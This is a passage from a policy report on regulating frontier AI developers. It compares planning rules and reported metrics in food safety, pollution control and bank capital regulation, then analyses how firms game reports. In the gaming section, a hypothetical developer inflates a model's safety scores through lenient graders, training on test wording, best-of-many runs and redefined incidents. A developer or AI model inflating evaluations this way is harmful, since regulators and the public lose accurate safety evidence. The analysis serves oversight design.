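Safe harbours are the usual answer, and Kolt and colleagues proposed them for AI developers in 2024. But a reckless company could file a form and escape responsibility for harm. A narrower safe harbour would stop anyone from using the report itself against the developer but leave the developer liable for whatever investigators could prove from other evidence. It could also exclude reports that were late or left out important facts. Companies that stay silent also face legal risks, since California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly deceiving the public about the incidents.

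## How management-based regulation works in food, pollution control and banking

Regulators of food factories, chemical plants and banks had to choose between methods and outcome metrics decades before frontier AI models existed. Coglianese and Lazer used cases from food, chemical safety and pollution to work out when a regulator should require firms to plan, instead of prescribing their equipment or setting a result they must achieve.

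### When planning rules make sense

If a regulator can measure results easily, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. If results are hard to measure but firms work in much the same way and their technology is stable, the regulator can require every firm to use one good piece of equipment. Management-based rules suit cases where results are hard to measure and firms either differ greatly or change quickly. In those cases, firms know things about their own risks that would be very hard for the regulator to learn.

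American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but meat sometimes has to leave the factory before the results arrive. Chemical safety is even harder to check, because accidents are rare and no simple test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely. The main federal rule on preventing chemical accidents also covered more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to wastewater treatment plants.

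Frontier AI meets these conditions for slightly different reasons. There are few developers, so a well-staffed agency could study each one. But their technology changes within months, and catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure safety by counting them. The case for planning rules therefore depends more on the speed of change and the difficulty of measuring safety than on the variety of firms.

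A planning rule may not work even when the conditions are met. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the features that make results hard to measure may also make it hard for officials to recognise good management.

### Making a plan and following it

A regulator also has to decide whether firms must follow their plans. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Let P₁ be the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. A firm that has already made a plan will carry it out if

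M > −P₂.

With an expected penalty of $80,000, for example, the firm would accept a loss of up to $80,000 to comply.

Without any penalties, the firm plans only if the expected gain exceeds C. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, so it is worth doing if it costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that would help the public but cost the firm $2 million, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it. The expected gain becomes

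0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

so the firm is better off not looking. A duty to follow plans can therefore discourage planning unless the regulator also requires firms to plan. Food safety rules impose both duties, as does California's SB 53. A planning duty alone may be enough if the measures that firms discover tend to pay for themselves.

### A juice maker's plan

Hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP, is a method for finding and controlling the steps in food production where something dangerous could happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made it compulsory for most juice makers in a 2001 rule, which took effect between 2002 and 2004 depending on the size of the business. Since 1998, makers of untreated juice had been able to sell it with a warning label. The new rule ended that option except for shops and farm stands that sell only to consumers.

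FDA (2001) considered carrying out more inspections or requiring all juice makers to pasteurise. It preferred HACCP partly because no two juice makers use the same ingredients, process and building. It also valued the records HACCP requires, because weeks of records may show that a critical temperature is slowly falling, while an inspector who visits once sees only one day's production.

FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) uses a worked example for apple juice to show what the maker has to do.

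The maker starts by listing what could go wrong at each step, from the delivery of apples to the shipping of bottles. The list includes the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum*, bits of metal from the grinder, pesticides, and patulin, a toxin found in mouldy apples that survives pasteurisation. The maker then judges how severe each hazard is and whether it is reasonably likely to occur. In the example, the maker rules out pesticides because harmful residues are unlikely in American fruit. The judgement about likelihood is probably the most important one in the plan, since the maker doesn't have to control a hazard it considers unlikely.

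Next, the maker identifies the critical control points, which are the steps where control is essential. In the example, these are receiving the apples, removing damaged ones, screening the juice and pasteurising it. The grinder produces the metal fragments, but grinding isn't a critical control point because the screen catches them later.

Each control point needs a critical limit. For the pasteuriser, it is at least 160°F (71°C) for at least six seconds. Some limits aren't numbers. At delivery, the limit is a supplier's guarantee that the shipment contains no apples that fell to the ground.

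The maker also states in the plan who will monitor each limit, how and how often. The pasteuriser has a continuous temperature recorder, which its operator checks every hour. If the temperature falls to 155°F, the operator sets the affected juice aside and adjusts the machine. The maker then reprocesses the juice, destroys it or sends it for non-food use.

Finally, the maker has to check the system itself. Staff compare the temperature recorder with a thermometer every day and calibrate the thermometer every year. A trained person reviews the monitoring records within a week, and at least once a year the maker reviews whether the whole plan is still adequate.

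FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, the text of the juice rule, requires an employee or consultant with suitable training or experience to write the hazard analysis and the plan. The most responsible person on site must sign both. The records must contain the actual measurements, so "temperature satisfactory" wouldn't be enough. Inspectors may read and copy the records, but the public generally can't. According to FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2003), a juice maker must record that it reviewed customer complaints but doesn't have to show the complaints to the agency.

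FDA doesn't approve these plans in advance. Its inspectors review them afterwards. For juice, FDA's *Juice HACCP Inspection Program* (2010) provides for inspections of makers and importers and for verification samples. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the lack of advance approval to FDA's small budget. Canada, with more resources, approves fish processors' plans before they take effect.

### The number in the juice rule

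The juice rule also sets a number. The maker's treatment must reduce the most resistant dangerous microorganism likely to occur in the juice by at least "5 log", or a factor of 10⁵. If N₀ is the number of these germs before treatment and N the number after it, the rule requires

N ≤ N₀ / 100,000.

At most ten of every million germs would survive. The requirement was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Process controls*, the government's online text of the regulation.

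FDA calls this a performance standard because the maker can choose how to meet it. For apple juice of normal acidity, heating at 160°F for six seconds or at 180°F for 0.3 seconds is enough, and a maker could use ultraviolet light or high pressure instead. But the maker can't use a drop in total bacteria to show that the juice meets the standard, since a treatment might kill the harmless bacteria and leave the dangerous ones alive.

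The standard applies to the treatment and doesn't limit how many germs may remain in a bottle. Juice that started with 100 million germs could still contain 1,000. Most makers don't have to test the finished juice, as long as they can show that the treatment works and that they applied it.

Citrus juice is an exception if the maker treats the surface of the fruit instead of the juice. The maker must then test a 20-millilitre sample for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of contamination, for every 1,000 gallons produced (and at least once every five working days at a small plant). If two samples in a run of seven test positive, the process counts as inadequate under the law. FDA chose this threshold because properly treated juice would fail by chance only about once in 1,000 runs. The tests help to check the process, but each sample is only about one part in 190,000 of the juice, so a clean one is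 weak evidence about the rest.

The US Department of Agriculture combines methods and numbers differently for meat and poultry. It requires HACCP plans, keeps inspectors in the plants, and has added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in samples. Hueth and Melkonyan observe that HACCP has elements of prescriptive, performance-based and management-based standards.

### Pollution plans and pounds released

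In the early 1980s several children in Woburn, Massachusetts, developed leukaemia, and many residents blamed toxic waste. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how an environmental group then seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. To avoid this, industry negotiated a compromise, which the legislature passed unanimously in 1989.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to trace how the chemicals move through their operations, write a plan for using less, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the legal criteria, but the plant doesn't have to follow the plan or reach any target, and the plan stays confidential. Legislators hoped that managers who had to look for savings would find some worth pursuing. By 2006,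 fourteen states had similar laws.

The state's regulations on what a plan must contain are loose, requiring a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. By contrast, the federal Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) accident rules list eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors can't enforce a vague rule consistently, but that a very detailed one removes the flexibility that made planning attractive. California faces the same tradeoff in deciding how much detail to require in AI developers' frameworks.

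The federal Toxics Release Inventory requires plants to report quantities of toxic chemicals rather than plans. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A month after the disaster, the public learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in West Virginia, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

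At the time of GAO's report, the inventory covered 581 chemicals and 30 groups of chemicals. A plant that used more than a threshold amount of one had to report each year how many pounds it had released into the air, water and soil, and how much it had recycled, treated or sent elsewhere for disposal. Anyone can search the results by postcode, chemical or type of plant. Plants produce the figures themselves, and the law allows reasonable estimates, so they don't have to install new instruments to measure every release. EPA can inspect plants and penalise those that break the reporting rules.

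The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a plant that reports 50,000 pounds complies as fully as one that reports 500. Pounds are also a crude measure of danger, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others and some plants have far more neighbours. EPA therefore built a separate model that combines the reported releases with data on toxicity and population. Heron's 97% refusal rate is similarly crude because it counts every request equally.

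Small changes to a reporting rule can remove a lot of information. In December 2006, EPA raised the main limit for using a short form from 500 to 2,000 pounds for most chemicals. The short form omits detailed quantities. EPA estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of the pounds reported nationally, but GAO calculated that it could remove more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 detailed reports, many of them important to particular communities. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

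### Banks' models and the regulator's stress test

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Under the first Basel accord, a 1988 international agreement between bank supervisors, a bank generally needed capital equal to 8% of its loans to companies, however safe or risky the borrower. A $1 million loan required $80,000 of capital. Supervisors came to see this rule as too crude, because it penalised banks for making very safe loans.

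The second accord, Basel II, let banks use their own models. A research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes how this worked in Germany from 2007. Banks could stay with a standard approach, which didn't use their own estimates of risk, or apply to use the internal-ratings approach, which did. Supervisors approved a model only once they were comfortable that it was reliable. They did this one portfolio at a time, so a bank could have loans under both approaches.

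Under internal ratings, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at that point and what share the bank will lose. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost × amount owed.

A $1 million loan with a 1% chance of default and a 45% loss on default has an expected loss of $4,500. Capital has to cover much worse years than the average, so the bank enters its estimates into a Basel Committee formula meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. For a two-and-a-half-year loan to a large company, the formula gives a capital requirement of about $74,000. If the bank's model put the chance of default at 0.5%, the requirement would be about $56,000.

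The model is only partly the bank's own, because the bank supplies the estimates but regulators wrote the formula, including its assumptions about how often borrowers default together. In 2017, after concerns that some banks' models produced implausibly low capital requirements, the Basel Committee also agreed on a floor. Once this is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement is based, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approaches would give.

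A stress test differs because the regulator designs it. The regulator imagines a severe recession, perhaps with 10% unemployment and house prices down by a third, and estimates how much capital each bank would have left. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%. If it lost $9 billion in the recession and earned $4 billion from its other business, its capital would fall to $7 billion. With risk-weighted assets unchanged, its ratio would be 7%, still above the basic Basel minimum of 4.5% for the best-quality capital.

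Regulators differ in how much of the stress test calculation they leave to the banks. The US Federal Reserve writes the scenario and runs its own models on data the banks submit. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board designs the recession scenario and the European Banking Authority prescribes the method. The banks then do the calculations with their own models, and supervisors challenge the results. The Federal Reserve and the European Banking Authority both publish results for individual banks. In a comparable test of Heron, the regulator would write the requests, and either its staff or the developer could run the test under the regulator's conditions.

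### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who writes the method | Who sees the method | What number accompanies it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP for juice | The juice maker | FDA inspectors | At least a 100,000-fold cut in the most resistant germ | The maker's trained reviewer, then FDA inspectors |
| Massachusetts pollution plans | The plant | The authorised planner; the state receives a planning report | No target | The authorised planner |
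| Toxics Release Inventory | EPA sets the form; the plant measures or estimates | Mainly the plant; the public sees the results | Pounds released of each chemical | EPA; outsiders can compare the figures |
| Banks' internal ratings | The bank, using a Basel formula | The supervisor | Estimated default rates and the capital they require | The supervisor, before the bank uses the model |
| Bank stress tests | The regulator | Banks and the public see the scenario and a description of the method | Capital left after an imagined recession | The regulator |

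Few of these regimes rely on methods alone. The Massachusetts law comes closest, but the plants it covers must also report to the Toxics Release Inventory if they meet the federal thresholds. In juice and banking, the method and the number depend on each other. An inspector who knows that a pasteuriser ran at 160°F for six seconds still needs evidence that this treatment achieves the required 100,000-fold cut in pathogens. Without that requirement, the inspector and the juice maker would have no agreed standard for how much treatment is enough. Firms that write their own methods show them mainly to officials or authorised specialists, while the published figures are mostly results, such as pounds released or capital left after a stress test.

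## Gaming: how firms distort what they report

Juice makers, chemical plants and banks supply most of the evidence that regulators use to judge them, so they have a reason and an opportunity to make it look good. A firm can game this evidence by lying, but it can often do so without lying.

A firm is gaming its report only if it makes the report improve more than safety does, and does so because it benefits from a better report. Suppose Heron's 97% is too high because the automated grader mistook some dangerous answers for refusals. The regulator would see the same 97% whether nobody at the company had noticed, which would be an honest error, or someone had noticed and kept the grader for the sake of the score, which would be gaming.

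The pattern of errors can help an outsider tell gaming from honest error. Honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and they shouldn't grow with the money at stake. But honest errors can also all fall in one direction if firms make the same mistake. Banks that built their models on data from prosperous years, for example, will all underestimate their losses in a recession. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing firms, or parts of one firm, that faced the same conditions but had different amounts to gain from misreporting.

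Gaming also differs from real improvement that is limited to what the regulator measures. If Heron's developer knows that the regulator tests for help with biological weapons, it might train Heron to refuse all such requests, including ones worded nothing like the test. Heron would then be safer in that area, and its higher score would be accurate. But if the developer reassigned engineers who were working to prevent Heron from helping with hacking, Heron may be no safer overall. A regulator who treats the score as a measure of general safety would then be wrong, even though the developer didn't cheat.

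### Why effort follows the measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in 1991 with a multitask model. A worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker moves effort away from the others. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

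Say that Heron's developer has 100 hours of safety work to allocate each week. It can spend m hours teaching Heron to refuse dangerous requests, which the regulator measures, and u hours securing its test machines, which nobody outside measures. The easy gains come first in both tasks, so the hours produce √m and √u units of safety. The company values both equally, but the regulator adds a reward b for each unit that shows up in the score. The company then maximises

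(1 + b)√m + √u, where m + u = 100.

It does best when one more hour would be worth the same on either task, which happens when m/u = (1 + b)².

| Reward for the score (b) | Hours on refusals | Hours on test machines | Measured safety | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

As the reward rises from 0 to 2, the score improves by 34% while total safety falls by 11%.

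The fall depends on the fixed budget of 100 hours. If a reward of 1 also led the company to add 25 hours, it would spend 100 on refusals and 25 on the machines, and total safety would rise to 15. Measuring one task can therefore increase safety if it brings in new effort. Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies when effort mostly moves from one task to another. In that case, a weak reward for the measured task may work better than a strong one, and sometimes no reward is best.

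So far the company has only done honest work in the wrong proportions. Now suppose its engineers can also train Heron on the exact wording of the test, which raises the score without protecting anyone. If an hour of this raises the score more than an hour of real work, a large enough reward will lead them to spend less time on both real tasks. The same incentive leads developers to inflate benchmark scores by practicing on similar questions or picking the best of many runs.

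### Plants that drop out of the figures

A firm can make its reported figures look better by falling below a reporting threshold, because it then no longer has to report. Massachusetts requires a plant to report on a toxic chemical only if it handles more than a certain amount in a year. For chemicals that a plant uses in ways other than manufacturing or processing them, such as cleaning solvents, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9A* sets a general threshold of 10,000 pounds a year and a threshold of 1,000 pounds for more hazardous substances.

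A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 has to report the release. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases the same share, it will release about 1,890 pounds and report nothing. Its reported releases will have dropped to zero after a real reduction of 6%.

Using Massachusetts data, Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimated that up to 40% of the observed decline in reported toxic releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report. If an analyst ignored the reporting thresholds and sorted plants into four equal groups by performance, up to 45% of the placements could be wrong. Random sorting would get 75% wrong, so the rankings still contained some information, but a resident who used them to compare two local factories could easily have been misled.

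Both of Bennear's figures are upper limits, and they don't show how much of the non-reporting was deliberate. One plant may drop below 10,000 pounds because it lost a customer, and another because it found a safer solvent. A third may cut its use by a few hundred pounds to avoid the paperwork. Only the third is gaming the threshold, but all three make the state's total understate actual use. The state's *2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* warns that its data are incomplete because they leave out small employers, some industries and any use below the thresholds.

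A definition of "incident" works much like a threshold. If the developer decides that Heron's four incidents fall just short of the legal definition, the reported count drops from four to zero even though Heron hasn't changed. A regulator could limit this distortion by requiring a firm that stops reporting to file one more report explaining why, so the plant with 9,900 pounds of solvent would have to disclose that it was just under the threshold.

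### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen gamed the test itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A laboratory test is easy to recognise because the car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

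The laboratory figures were accurate, and the cars would have passed every time a regulator repeated the test, even with better instruments and stricter supervision. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the cars' emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

American rules already required carmakers to describe any device that changed how the emission controls worked, but Volkswagen left this software out of its applications. Requiring disclosure of the method therefore did not reveal the cheating, although it gave the authorities a clear violation to charge once they knew about the software. A written description offers little protection against a company willing to conceal what it does until someone has other evidence.

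### Approved models that underestimated risk

German banks provide the best evidence on how firms distort methods that a regulator has examined. Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank needed less capital for a loan if its approved model gave the loan a lower chance of default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) found that the approved models underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

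On its own, that could be an honest error, since the data run from 2008 to 2012 and include a recession. But Behn and colleagues could compare two groups of loans at the same banks. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose to use their own models, and supervisors approved those models one portfolio at a time. So for several years these banks had some loans whose capital requirement depended on their estimates and others whose requirement didn't, and they reported a chance of default for both.

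A later version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), gives averages for the two groups of loans at those 45 banks:

| | Estimate affects capital | Model awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Capital per €100 lent, under the new formula | €3.92 | €4.72 |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

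The loans with lower reported risk defaulted more often, and the banks held less capital against them. Where the risk estimates had no effect on capital, they closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company. For example, a toolmaker might have a loan from one bank in an approved portfolio and a loan from another bank in a portfolio awaiting approval. Both banks must estimate the chance that the toolmaker defaults within a year, and their estimates shouldn't depend on the terms of either loan. Yet for the same company in the same year, the reported chance was 22% to 29% lower for loans in approved portfolios, where it affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, correcting that gap would raise the requirement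 by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The order of approval is unlikely to explain the difference. Banks had to start with the portfolios where they had the most data and the best models, so the estimates for those portfolios should have been more accurate.

The errors were also larger where banks had more to gain from them. Required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for the safest borrowers, so lowering a low estimate saves more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Using the actual default rate would have raised the required capital from €1.90 to €6.10 per €100 of unsecured lending. In the quarter with the highest estimates, it would have raised it from €13.50 to only €14.30. Sorting loans by their estimates exaggerates this pattern, because the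 lowest quarter would contain many underestimates even if banks made only honest mistakes. But honest mistakes would also tend to make the highest estimates too high, and those were too low as well. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with more.

Across all the approved portfolios, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

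Estimates for existing loans didn't change much when the bank moved them to the new system. The problem was worse for new loans. Among loans whose estimates later affected capital, the estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated defaults by more than the estimates for those made in the year before. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. The banks couldn't rewrite an approved model without permission, but their staff chose some of what went into it. A loan officer who had doubts about the toolmaker's management might record them when nothing depended on the estimate and leave them out when they would cost the bank money. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, but they compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

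A more innocent explanation is that optimistic banks won more business. Suppose three banks honestly estimate the toolmaker's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan, so it probably wins the customer. The supervisor then sees only that bank's estimate of 1%, which is half the true figure.

Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but the interest rates are evidence against it as a full explanation. Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the default figures because Behn and colleagues had to reconstruct the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 observations. A bank might also charge more because its customer has nowhere else to borrow. Still, the errors appear mainly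 when they save the bank money and are largest where they save the most, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

This was hard for supervisors to spot because they assessed the models one at a time, had hundreds to get through and didn't see the interest rates. Approval also covered the model only as it stood on a particular date, so it couldn't guarantee that people would keep entering the same information once they had something to gain from changing it.

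*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of this kind of regulation, favours simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, combined with strong capital requirements. Simple rules are easier to check, but they don't remove the incentive to game, and banks have gamed them before. Under the flat 8% rule of 1988, a bank could earn more by choosing riskier borrowers without holding any extra capital against them.

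### Plans written for show

A firm can also comply with a planning rule by producing a document that nobody intends to use. BP needed its 2009 plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert. Someone had evidently copied material from a plan for colder waters, and nobody had checked it carefully enough to notice the errors.

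The economics of a plan written for show are simple. Suppose a serious analysis of Heron's risks would cost $200,000 and a lawyer could adapt an old one for $5,000. The developer saves $195,000 by choosing the lawyer. If the regulator has a 10% chance of recognising the result as empty, the penalty has to exceed

$195,000 / 0.1 = $1.95 million

before the serious analysis becomes the cheaper choice. California's cap is $1 million per violation. The calculation ignores any benefit the company gets from understanding its own risks, which could be much larger than either figure, and any damage to its reputation. It also assumes that the empty plan breaks the law, which may be hard to prove if the law is vague about what a plan must contain.

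A plan can be useless even when no one is gaming the rules. A conscientious safety officer may write a good plan that managers then ignore. The effect on anyone who depends on the plan is similar to that of gaming, but the remedy differs. The officer needs authority over the managers, while catching a company that bought a template takes a regulator that can tell a template from a real plan.

Specific details commit a firm to something an inspector can look for. A juice maker's plan, for example, might name the pasteuriser, the temperature and the person who checks it. A developer's promise of "appropriate testing before release" is too vague to check. But firms can also meet detailed requirements with detailed boilerplate, especially if the regulator publishes a checklist and gives credit for every item that appears.

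### When the regulator reveals its own test

Requiring Heron's developer to show its testing methods to a regulator gives the regulator information it lacked. People also use the word "transparency" for requiring the regulator to show its test to the developer, which is very different because it tells the developer what it has to pass.

The US Federal Reserve has spent two years debating how much to reveal about its annual stress test, which helps set how much capital each large bank must hold. The public has long been able to see the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), the text of a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr. Banks wanted more disclosure, and industry groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models and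 scenarios. PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025) describes a plan to publish full documentation of the models every year, including their equations, coefficients and limitations.

A bank that has the coefficients can calculate its test result for any set of loans before making them. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 4% loss on a type of property loan in a severe recession, while the bank's own staff expect 8%. If the bank lent $10 billion of this type, the test would show a loss of $400 million, half of what the bank expects. Without the equations, the bank would have to guess from past results which loans the model underestimates losses on.

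Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would do this. He also expected them to make their balance sheets look better for the test and to buy temporary protection against the published scenario, even though they couldn't realistically keep that protection in a crisis. Consistent with Holmström and Milgrom's model, he was also concerned that banks that know the Fed's models may concentrate on those and invest less in finding risks for themselves. If they all rely on the same models, they may also crowd into the same assets, so that an error in the Fed's equations would endanger the whole system.

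Barr thinks public comment would also weaken the models. Banks will object to errors that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose a model overstates losses by $1 billion at each of five banks and understates them by $1 billion at each of five others, and so is right on average. If the first five complain and the Fed corrects their results, the model now understates losses by an average of $500 million per bank, even though every correction was justified. Academics and consumer groups can comment too, but they have less money at stake.

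Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, sees public comment as a way to find mistakes. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones from models that reflected the feedback. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) quotes Bowman as saying the delay would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" and make the models fairer and the Fed more accountable. Her argument is reasonable, because a hidden error can cost a bank billions, and a bank that doesn't know how the Fed reached a result can't easily show that the result is wrong. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because the freeze left banks with requirements based on outdated risks. He took it as a sign that the test was already stagnating.

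The Fed adopted its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to Bao Yilong (2026, in Chinese). The Fed expects capital requirements to swing about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level. Bowman said the reforms keep the test transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. Barr, who cast the only vote against, said they would significantly weaken the test.

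Barr and the Fed disagree partly about facts. In 2025 Barr calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed said that changes to its model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

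The first results don't show whether banks are gaming the test. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that large banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. Gaming could explain the smaller fall, but the banks had unusually little to gain from it because their capital requirements were frozen, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones. Better evidence of gaming would be banks shifting over several years towards loans whose risks the published models understate.

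Barr has the stronger argument about gaming, and even the Fed's proposal accepted that gaming would increase, though it didn't estimate by how much. Whether the increase is worth it depends on how many errors commenters find. As one safeguard, the final rules subject banks with large trading businesses to two market shocks each year, and the Fed uses whichever causes the larger loss, so a bank would have to protect itself against both. The Fed could also have published old models after replacing them, much as a test owner can release retired questions. But it can't take back equations it has already published, except by changing the models.

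None of this is a good argument against requiring AI developers to describe their own tests. Heron's developer already knows how it tested Heron, so describing the method to an official doesn't make the test easier to pass. The Fed's experience is relevant if the official builds a separate test and has to decide how much of it to show the developer.

### What it takes to game a number or a method

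A firm can game a number without stating anything false. Volkswagen's cars did produce the reported emissions results in the laboratory, and a plant just below the reporting threshold has nothing it must report. Readers can't tell from the number alone how the firm obtained it, so they can't distinguish a gamed 97% from an earned one.

To game a description of its methods, a firm has to leave something out, write vaguely or describe work it didn't do. A competent reader can spot vagueness, although the law may not give that reader any way to object. An omission is harder to see, but the firm risks having an employee or an outside test reveal it later, though in Volkswagen's case that took years.

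Supervisors had examined the German banks' methods and still received misleading numbers, which complicates the comparison. But the same banks gave fairly accurate estimates when their capital didn't depend on them, so the problem seems to have come from the reward attached to the estimates. A law that only requires Heron's developer to describe its tests gives it less reason to distort the results. If the regulator later decides that Heron can't be released with a score above 60% on the virology questions, the developer will have a reason to allow fewer attempts, tighten the token limit or choose a stricter grader. It could defend each choice on technical grounds. A full description would at least record those choices, so an official could ask how changing them would affect the score.

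Behn and colleagues could expose the banks' underestimates because they had a record of later defaults. The approved portfolios contained around 50,000 loans, and 1,000 or more defaulted each year. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's risk estimate against.

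## Auditability: whether an outsider can check a disclosure

Heron's developer reports that it gave Heron 50 attempts at each of 300 virology questions, with the filters off, and that Heron answered 41% correctly. An outsider could check this in three ways. In a compliance check, an auditor checks whether the developer followed the procedure it described, for example by looking for 15,000 attempts in the logs. In an adequacy check, someone with enough expertise judges whether the procedure, if followed exactly, could support the developer's conclusion. In a repeat test, someone else follows the same procedure and sees whether the result is similar.

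A disclosure can pass one of these checks and fail another. Volkswagen's cars would have passed the laboratory test every time it was repeated, but the test was inadequate because their software detected when it was being run. Heron's developer might have kept perfect records of a test that used the wrong questions. The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 is mainly a compliance check, so it could miss such a flaw.

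To check compliance, an auditor needs records and some reason to think they are complete. Repeating a test requires the same version of the model, suitable questions and enough computing power. The auditor must also allow for chance, because two honestly obtained scores could differ by up to about eight points if each came from a different set of 300 questions. Adequacy is the hardest to settle because it depends on judgement, and experts may disagree. An outsider who has only the 41% score can't check compliance or adequacy.

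### Auditors chosen by the factory

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and filed a report with the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed new certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

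Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

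Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to recheck a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors there had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were also strangely similar, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

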